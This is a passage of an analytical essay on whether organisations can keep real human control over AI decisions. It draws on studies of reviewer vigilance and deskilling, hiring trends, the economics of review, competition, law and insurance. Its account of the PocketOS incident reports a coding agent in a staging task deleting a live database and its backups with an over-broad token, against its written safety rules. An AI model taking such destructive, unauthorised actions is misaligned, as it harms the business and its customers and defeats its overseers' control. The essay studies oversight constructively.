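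The reply is convincing for decisions that an organisation makes repeatedly, as long as the people who review the samples can recognise a better option when they see one. It doesn't work for a decision made only once. A company considering a merger can't check 20 similar ones to find out whether its AI tends to leave out an important risk. To keep real control, its executives would have to follow the analysis as it develops, question the assumptions and have someone work through the main alternatives separately. They might save little time compared with working without AI. But few companies consider more than a handful of mergers a year, so they can spend months of human work on each one while agents handle thousands of payments a day.

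## Whether people stay able and willing to supervise

Leaving a few important decisions to people works only if they still pay attention and know the work well enough to decide. Their attention and knowledge could both fade after months of approving what AI has done. A reviewer may sensibly stop checking, as the theory of delegation predicts, and a newcomer may never do the routine work through which people used to learn the job. Researchers have begun to measure whether this happens.

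### Attention when the AI is usually right

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that needed strong maths. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's real maths score. Some recruiters had no AI. He gave each of the others one of three AI recommendation systems and told them roughly how often it was right. The table leaves out the 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and the 12 practice applications.

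| Recommendations the recruiters saw | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 |
| From an AI that is right about 75% of the time | 75% | 30 |
| From an AI that is right about 85% of the time | 74% | 19 |
| From an AI that is right over 99% of the time | 85% | 19 |

The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters work harder, although people often cite this result as proof that good AI makes reviewers lazy. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer. The extra time came with little gain in accuracy. Recruiters with the weaker AI were one point more accurate than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be chance, and their advantage was only borderline significant on a finer scale that took recruiters' confidence into account.

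Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures, that the recruiters relied on the AI too little. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time alone, and the recruiters brought that down to 74% by overruling it. Collins also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They described one AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". He doubts the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in effort.

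The experiment is also old. Its algorithms predicted a single score, and the recruiters worked for about an hour, which is too short to show how routine affects people. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines how people oversee today's agents. Participants said they checked more when the stakes were high and let minor results through, and some said they did this deliberately to focus their effort. Others had stopped checking without noticing. One only realised it when an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". An organisation would want people to check less only by deliberate choice, which resembles approval by exception, and would want to prevent them from lapsing unawares. But the two can look the same from outside, and the study found no single behaviour that reliably marked good oversight.

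### Approving less and interrupting more

The largest body of data on how supervision changes with experience has this same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn this off and let the agent run. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

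Anthropic thinks people move from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Its internal figures fit this. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models also improved over those months, which may explain most of the rise in success.

Someone who has turned off approvals has few ways to correct an agent other than interrupting it, so some rise in interruptions is likely even if people are paying less attention overall. Most interruptions also weren't corrections. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected something, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others happened because the user already had what they needed. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupted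 to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. The study doesn't measure how many turns contained a mistake, so it is unclear whether 3% is a lot.

Data from other companies' agents, which use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, tend to support the worried interpretation. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work. Both explanations are reasonable, but people were still least involved in the most complex work. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, which limits the damage, but that would still be 8,000 in every million.

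The pattern may have other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that some people may be changing a default setting they never liked. Users who reach 750 sessions are also those who kept using the agent, and they may have trusted it more from the start. The pattern may not carry over from software, which people can easily test, to work such as judging claims.

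Planting the same mistakes in the sessions of new and experienced users would largely settle whether experienced users supervise better or worse. If they caught as many mistakes as new users while approving fewer steps, they would have kept real control with less effort. Until someone does this, we know from the figures that people change how they supervise, but not whether they get better or worse at it.

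### Skill when the AI is switched off

Paying attention helps reviewers little if they can no longer recognise mistakes. The most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

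Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work, the obvious remedy, didn't prevent it.

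But AI may not have caused the decline. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. In support of this, doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found without it in the earlier period. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients would lower both rates. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they couldn't adjust for how rushed the doctors were and had no record of how long each examination took. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

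In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
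| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse once it was removed, and the less experienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

These results don't quite contradict the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were switching between working with AI and without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, doctors might regain their skills during a year-long AI outage, but not during one that lasts an afternoon. The trial is also too small to rule out a real decline. For experienced doctors, its uncertainty range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

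The evidence beyond these two studies is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and treats it as an early signal. Finding polyps also depends mostly on looking carefully, so a lapse in vigilance could produce the same figures as a loss of skill. Supervising contracts or insurance claims requires a different kind of knowledge, which could fade faster or more slowly.

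### Learning the work in the first place

Unlike the experienced doctors, newcomers still have to acquire their skills. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial from Anthropic. They had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, either with or without an AI assistant, and then take a quiz. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of coding agents needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, so learning without AI took almost no extra time in this trial.

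How people used the AI also mattered. Those who asked it to explain things scored much better than those who had it write the code and moved on, but people chose their own approach, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments. AI often improves performance on the task at hand but leaves later unaided ability unchanged or lower, and much depends on how the interaction is designed. Training with AI may also help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors and relied on past records rather than random assignment.

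An employer may not notice whether its trainees are using AI alongside practice or in place of it. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that programmers who do either can produce the same work. Yao followed 10,419 users of an online programming site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results are consistent with the competitions' qualifying rounds letting in people who use AI alongside practice and keeping out people who use it in place of practice. Elite programmers are an unusual group, but the same idea would work in an office. A firm could require anyone who will approve AI's work to pass a test without AI, which takes a few hours per person rather than part of every working day.

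### Where the next supervisors come from

All this assumes that firms keep hiring beginners. Anthropic's own share of junior engineers has fallen, and there are signs of something similar elsewhere. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall began in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after the pandemic, so economists still disagree about how much of it AI explains.

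This won't necessarily cause a shortage of supervisors. Suppose an industry needs 100 experienced reviewers, each of whom stays 20 years, and one beginner in three eventually becomes a reviewer. It has to replace five reviewers a year, so it must hire 15 beginners a year. If it hired only 13, it would eventually have about 87 reviewers. But if AI lets each reviewer cover twice as many cases, the industry needs only 50 and could halve its hiring without running short. A shortage is more likely if firms cut hiring faster than AI reduces the need for reviewers. They may do so because a firm that trains a beginner pays the whole cost, while a competitor can then hire that person.

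The remaining beginners will also need more deliberate teaching. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI makes mentors matter more in Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with experienced open-source developers. Mentoring takes up reviewers' time, so it is part of the cost of supervision, though few firms are likely to count it.

### Remedies and their cost

Older research on inspection offers the best tests of planted errors. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target. When half of the images contained one, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Reviewers of good AI are in much the same position, because most of what they see is right. In later experiments, people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. They also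 raised more false alarms, which in AI review would mean overruling more right decisions. Reading a contract is not much like searching an image, so a firm would have to check whether the effect carries over.

Taking turns is an even older remedy. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, to simulate watching radar. After about half an hour they began to miss more of the jumps, and a half-hour break restored their performance. If reviewers need to rest for as long as they review, supervision costs twice as much, and the claims office keeps 79% of the gain instead of 89%. If they can do other useful work in between, the office loses little more than the time they take to switch.

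In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested more directly whether it helps to make people commit to a view first. In their experiment, 199 people made decisions with an AI's help. Designs that forced people to think, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, made them less likely to accept wrong advice than explanations of the advice did. The most helpful designs were also the least popular, so a manager who introduces one should expect complaints and perhaps workarounds.

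Limits on caseload are harder to judge. The Polish figures would support them if workload caused the decline, but the study can't establish that it did. Letting handlers spend nine minutes on each claim instead of six would lower the share kept to 84%.

The claims office example shows what it might cost to keep supervisors capable. As before, processing a claim costs 100 by hand and 5 with AI, and a six-minute review costs 10. Adding one planted error for every ten real claims would raise the share of wrong decisions that handlers see from 1% to 10%. The trainees earn the same as handlers and produce nothing while they learn.

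| What the office pays for | Share of the gain kept | Highest output per human hour (manual work = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 89% | 10 |
| Review and planted errors | 88% | 9.1 |
| Review and one trainee for every five handlers | 87% | 8.3 |
| Review, with 5% of claims done entirely by hand | 85% | 6.9 |
| All of these | 81% | 5.4 |

The whole package reduces the saving by about nine percentage points, which many organisations could accept for decisions that matter. It also nearly halves the ceiling on output. Most of that reduction comes from the claims done by hand, which better AI doesn't help with. If quicker reviews cost 1 instead of 10, the full package would keep 93% of the gain, but its ceiling would rise only to about 14, compared with 100 for review alone.

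The 5% is a guess, because nobody has established how much practice keeps a supervisor competent. Comparing claims done by hand with the AI's answers also shows how often the AI is wrong, so an office that already audits a sample this way gets the practice with almost no extra work. If the Polish result is right, though, even doing half of the work unaided may not be enough. A claims office that did half of its claims by hand would keep only 45% of the gain.

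## Whether competition, liability and law let organisations keep control

An organisation that can afford capable, attentive supervisors may still lose business to a rival without them. Whether it can keep humans in control then depends largely on who pays for the mistakes that supervisors would have caught.

### Who pays for a mistake

A firm deciding whether to review cases may count only its own losses. Suppose AI gets 0.2% of cases wrong and the $20 review described earlier catches 70% of those errors. If each error costs the firm $500, the review saves it $0.70 per case, less than the $20 cost, so the firm skips the review. But if each error costs society a total of $20,000, the review prevents $28 of losses per case and is worth having. The table adds $5 per case for running the AI.

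| Cost per case | To the firm | To everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $6.00 | $39.00 | $45.00 |
| Review | $25.30 | $11.70 | $37.00 |

Dropping the review makes the firm $19.30 better off on each case and everyone else $27.30 worse off.

As AI improves, a firm in this position stops checking much too early. With these figures, the review is worth its cost to the firm only while the AI gets more than about 5.7% of cases wrong, but it is worth its cost to society as a whole until the error rate falls to about 0.14%.

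Some firms would like to keep the review anyway, but a rival without one can charge $19 less. That difference would probably decide who gets the business for a $30 service, but it's about 1% of the price of a $2,000 piece of legal work, and clients may hardly notice it. Competition therefore threatens human control most in cheap, high-volume services. Many key decisions are expensive to make, but refusing an insurance claim or job application can cost very little and matter a great deal to the person refused.

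### Losing control a little at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to remove people from decisions step by step, without any AI seizing power. They argue that as AI gets better and faster at choosing investments and managing supplies, firms that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand over control, perhaps until they can't compete at all. A firm can also expand more easily by copying an AI system than by adding experts, who take years to train. Employing people brings taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a kind of work, they invest less in the skills it requires, which leaves fewer people able to supervise the AI.

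The share of a market under human control can shrink even if no firm changes its policy. Suppose two firms start out the same size, and the one without human review grows 5% faster each year. The firm with human review starts with half of their combined business, but has 38% after ten years and 19% after 30.

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour. If AI replaces that labour, people lose wages, and with them much of the influence they have through strikes, boycotts and spending. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms that profit from replacing people to spend some of their wealth on shaping regulation and public opinion. That would weaken the law, the most obvious way to make firms pay for the harm they cause others.

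The argument describes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how fast they work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they commonly assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Interruptions are fairly common, at least for individual firms. Waymo, for example, lost its freeway service because its cars kept driving into closures. In the example of the two firms, a 5% annual chance of an accident that shut down the faster-growing firm would, on average, cancel out its advantage.

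Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to deploy agents that nobody has checked, because a firm keeps the gains and spreads the risk across society. They want liability rules under which firms pay for rare, large losses, so that reckless firms can't outcompete careful ones.

A law that limited AI to assisting people would come under similar pressure. In Ide and Talamàs's model, surplus computing power goes unused when AI can only advise, so a firm could profit by breaking the law and using it. The firm could hide this by having an employee click "approve" on every recommendation, so that the records showed AI assisting a person. An inspector would then have to test whether the employee ever noticed a bad recommendation, which is much harder than checking for a signature. Firms could also move the work to a country without such a law.

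### When the firm itself pays

The opposing view is that firms pay for far more of their mistakes than $500 in every $20,000. Customers leave, insurers raise premiums and courts award damages. In the example, the firm would keep the review once it bore about $14,300 of the $20,000 loss, or a little over 70%. A share that high may be realistic where one public failure can drive away many customers.

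PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, suffered a failure of this kind in April 2026. According to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. Using an access token with broad permissions, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, which wiped out the live database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took a single command and nine seconds.

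When someone asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, which is the "confession" in Crane's title. Written rules had therefore given PocketOS very little control. A token that couldn't delete live data would have prevented the loss, and requiring a person to confirm the deletion might have too. Confirmation costs almost nothing. If it takes $1 of someone's time and catches 70% of mistaken deletions, and each uncaught mistake costs $100,000, it pays for itself as long as more than one deletion in 70,000 is a mistake.

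PocketOS had a strong reason to prevent the deletion, since its own business was at stake. But the prospect of a loss leads a firm to guard only against risks it has noticed, and Crane blamed failures at two of the company's suppliers. PocketOS also didn't bear the whole loss. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the crisis lasted 30 hours and that the company's customers had to reconstruct months of booking records by hand.

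### What organisations choose

Firms gave AI agents less freedom over the summer of 2026, according to VentureBeat surveys described in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). If competition were already forcing people out of decisions, the surveys should show the opposite. VentureBeat asked whether organisations let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share already allowing some such changes, or preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

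The 56% combines the 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes with the 24% that were still building the systems they would need to do so. The 32% allowed them only for particular low-risk agents or changes, which is compatible with keeping people in charge of key decisions.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked at organisations without autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and these were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The July survey had different respondents. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the figure among people with the final say also dropped, from 88% to 61%. A month is too short for many organisations to rebuild their systems, so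 any real change was probably in their plans.

Some of them had reason to be cautious. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year.

A Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers also found close supervision (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). The share using agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year, but 63% said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention. "Intervention" could mean anything from approving a key decision to answering a small question. More relevant here, 60% said agents are blocked from making unapproved system changes.

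Surveys of executives suggest that full delegation of important work is rare. HFS Research (2026), an analyst firm, surveyed 505 executives at very large companies and found that 7% give AI high autonomy in critical workflows. A Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 leaders in July 2025 found that 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core processes alone (Fortune, 2025). Two companies that sell automation technology sponsored the second survey. It also asked about trust rather than practice, so the two figures don't show how much changed between the surveys.

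Usage records show what people actually do, but these cover only one company's customers. Anthropic classes use as automated when someone hands over a task with little further input. In September 2025, it reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automated, compared with about 50% of use on its Claude.ai app. The Claude.ai share was 45% by November, according to the January edition of the company's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026). In the March edition, Anthropic reported that the automated share of use through the programming interface had fallen sharply by February. Businesses have therefore delegated more than individuals, but neither group has moved steadily towards full delegation.

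The June 2026 edition measures how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic found that the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat app and its office agent, Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same kind of task. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Some of this difference may come from who uses each product, but it suggests that an organisation can change how much control its staff keep by giving them a different tool.

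None of these records covers what happens after the AI has finished. A business might have Claude process a thousand invoices automatically and then have a person approve every payment, while someone who has talked to Claude for an hour might follow its advice without checking it.

Stanford's SALT Lab studied the stakes of about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. In more than half of them, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it produced, according to Anthropic, which provided the data. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and for privacy reasons nobody could read them to check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 coding sessions, people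 also made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

Competition hasn't removed people from most important decisions so far. But firms' caution may not last, because much of it comes from doubts about reliability. In the Stack Overflow survey, 82% of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of agents' information. If errors become rarer, that concern should fade, and the checking rule suggests that many firms will then drop reviews that are still worth doing for everyone else's sake.

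### Human oversight in European law

A legal duty to keep human control protects careful firms, because their rivals have to pay for it too. The most important example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to design systems that the act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

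These requirements come close to real control. They don't require a person to approve every decision, though two people generally have to confirm an identification made by a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, oversight should suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so approval by exception could be enough. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, so a firm could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and still end up with people who approve everything. Green's objection to earlier policies, that people often can't do the oversight a rule demands, may therefore apply here too.

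Firms don't have to comply yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI built into products has until 2 August 2028. The delay gives a standards committee time to set out how developers can comply (Data Protection Report, 2026). It also gives firms 16 more months to build processes with little human control, which could be expensive to change later. Organisations already have a separate duty to support the development of their staff's AI literacy.

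National Law Review reports that the stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For insurance, the act lists only AI used to assess risk and set prices for life and health cover. Allianz's automated processing of food-spoilage and pet claims therefore appears to fall outside Article 14, and its employees decide on food-spoilage payouts because Allianz wants them to.

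### Rules on automated decisions

The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation reaches further. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or another law allows them. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

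Human intervention on request takes much less staff time than approving every decision. If a lender refuses 10% of applicants and 5% of those refused ask for a review, its staff have to review only 0.5% of applications. But the people who ask aren't necessarily the ones the AI treated wrongly. Someone who doesn't know that a refusal was a mistake may never ask.

A firm can't always avoid these rules by putting a person at the end of the process. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. California's privacy regulations, whose duties on automated decisions are due to start in January 2027, define human involvement more exactly. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority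 to change the decision. A manager who confirmed an AI's rejections of job applicants in 20 seconds each would probably fail that test. Britain loosened its rules in 2025 and now allows most significant automated decisions, provided that people can challenge them and obtain human intervention.

### Who is liable for an agent's acts

An AI agent has no legal personality and no money, so somebody else has to answer for what it does, usually the organisation that uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Similarly, under a uniform law that nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed its terms.

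A firm can be liable for harm and still not pay for all of it. Air Canada had to pay only about 800 Canadian dollars, and most people wouldn't go to a tribunal for that. In the opening example, $19,500 of each $20,000 loss falls on outsiders. If one in ten of them claims successfully, the firm can expect to pay $1,950 on top of its own $500, and a review that costs $20 is then worth only $3.43 to it. To make the review worthwhile, courts would have to award successful claimants about seven times their loss. Regulators can help with losses that are too small or too well hidden for individuals to pursue, such as when an insurer underpays thousands of claims by a few dollars each.

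The organisation may try to recover its money from the agent's supplier, but contracts often limit what suppliers owe. An EU directive that member states must implement by 9 December 2026 makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of fault. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal files but excludes data used for professional purposes, so a European company in PocketOS's position couldn't use it to claim for its database. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, which leaves many such disputes to national law.

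### How insurers treat AI errors

Insurance could turn a rare, large loss into a regular cost that managers notice. If the firm in the example were liable for the full $20,000, its insurer could expect to pay $40 per case without the review and $12 with it. The insurer could then offer firms that keep the review a discount of up to $28 per case, and any discount above $20 would more than cover the cost of the review. But the insurer would have to check how many errors the reviewers catch, because otherwise a firm whose reviewers approve everything could claim the same discount.

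Some insurers avoid the risk instead. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. These exclusions depend on whether AI was involved, so having people check the AI's output doesn't improve a firm's coverage.

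Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays out when an AI system performs worse than expected, though not for every mistake. Policies like this and the cover for ElevenLabs's voice agent give companies a reason to test their AI, but don't necessarily reward good human supervision, because an insurer may assess only the AI.

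A large uninsured firm has to pay for its own mistakes, which gives it a stronger reason to keep control. A small one may accept the risk because it can't lose more than it owns. If it has $1 million in assets and an error could cost others $50 million, it would pay at most a fiftieth of the damage. Many governments address the same problem among drivers by requiring liability insurance, and they could also require it of firms whose AI agents take actions that are hard to reverse.
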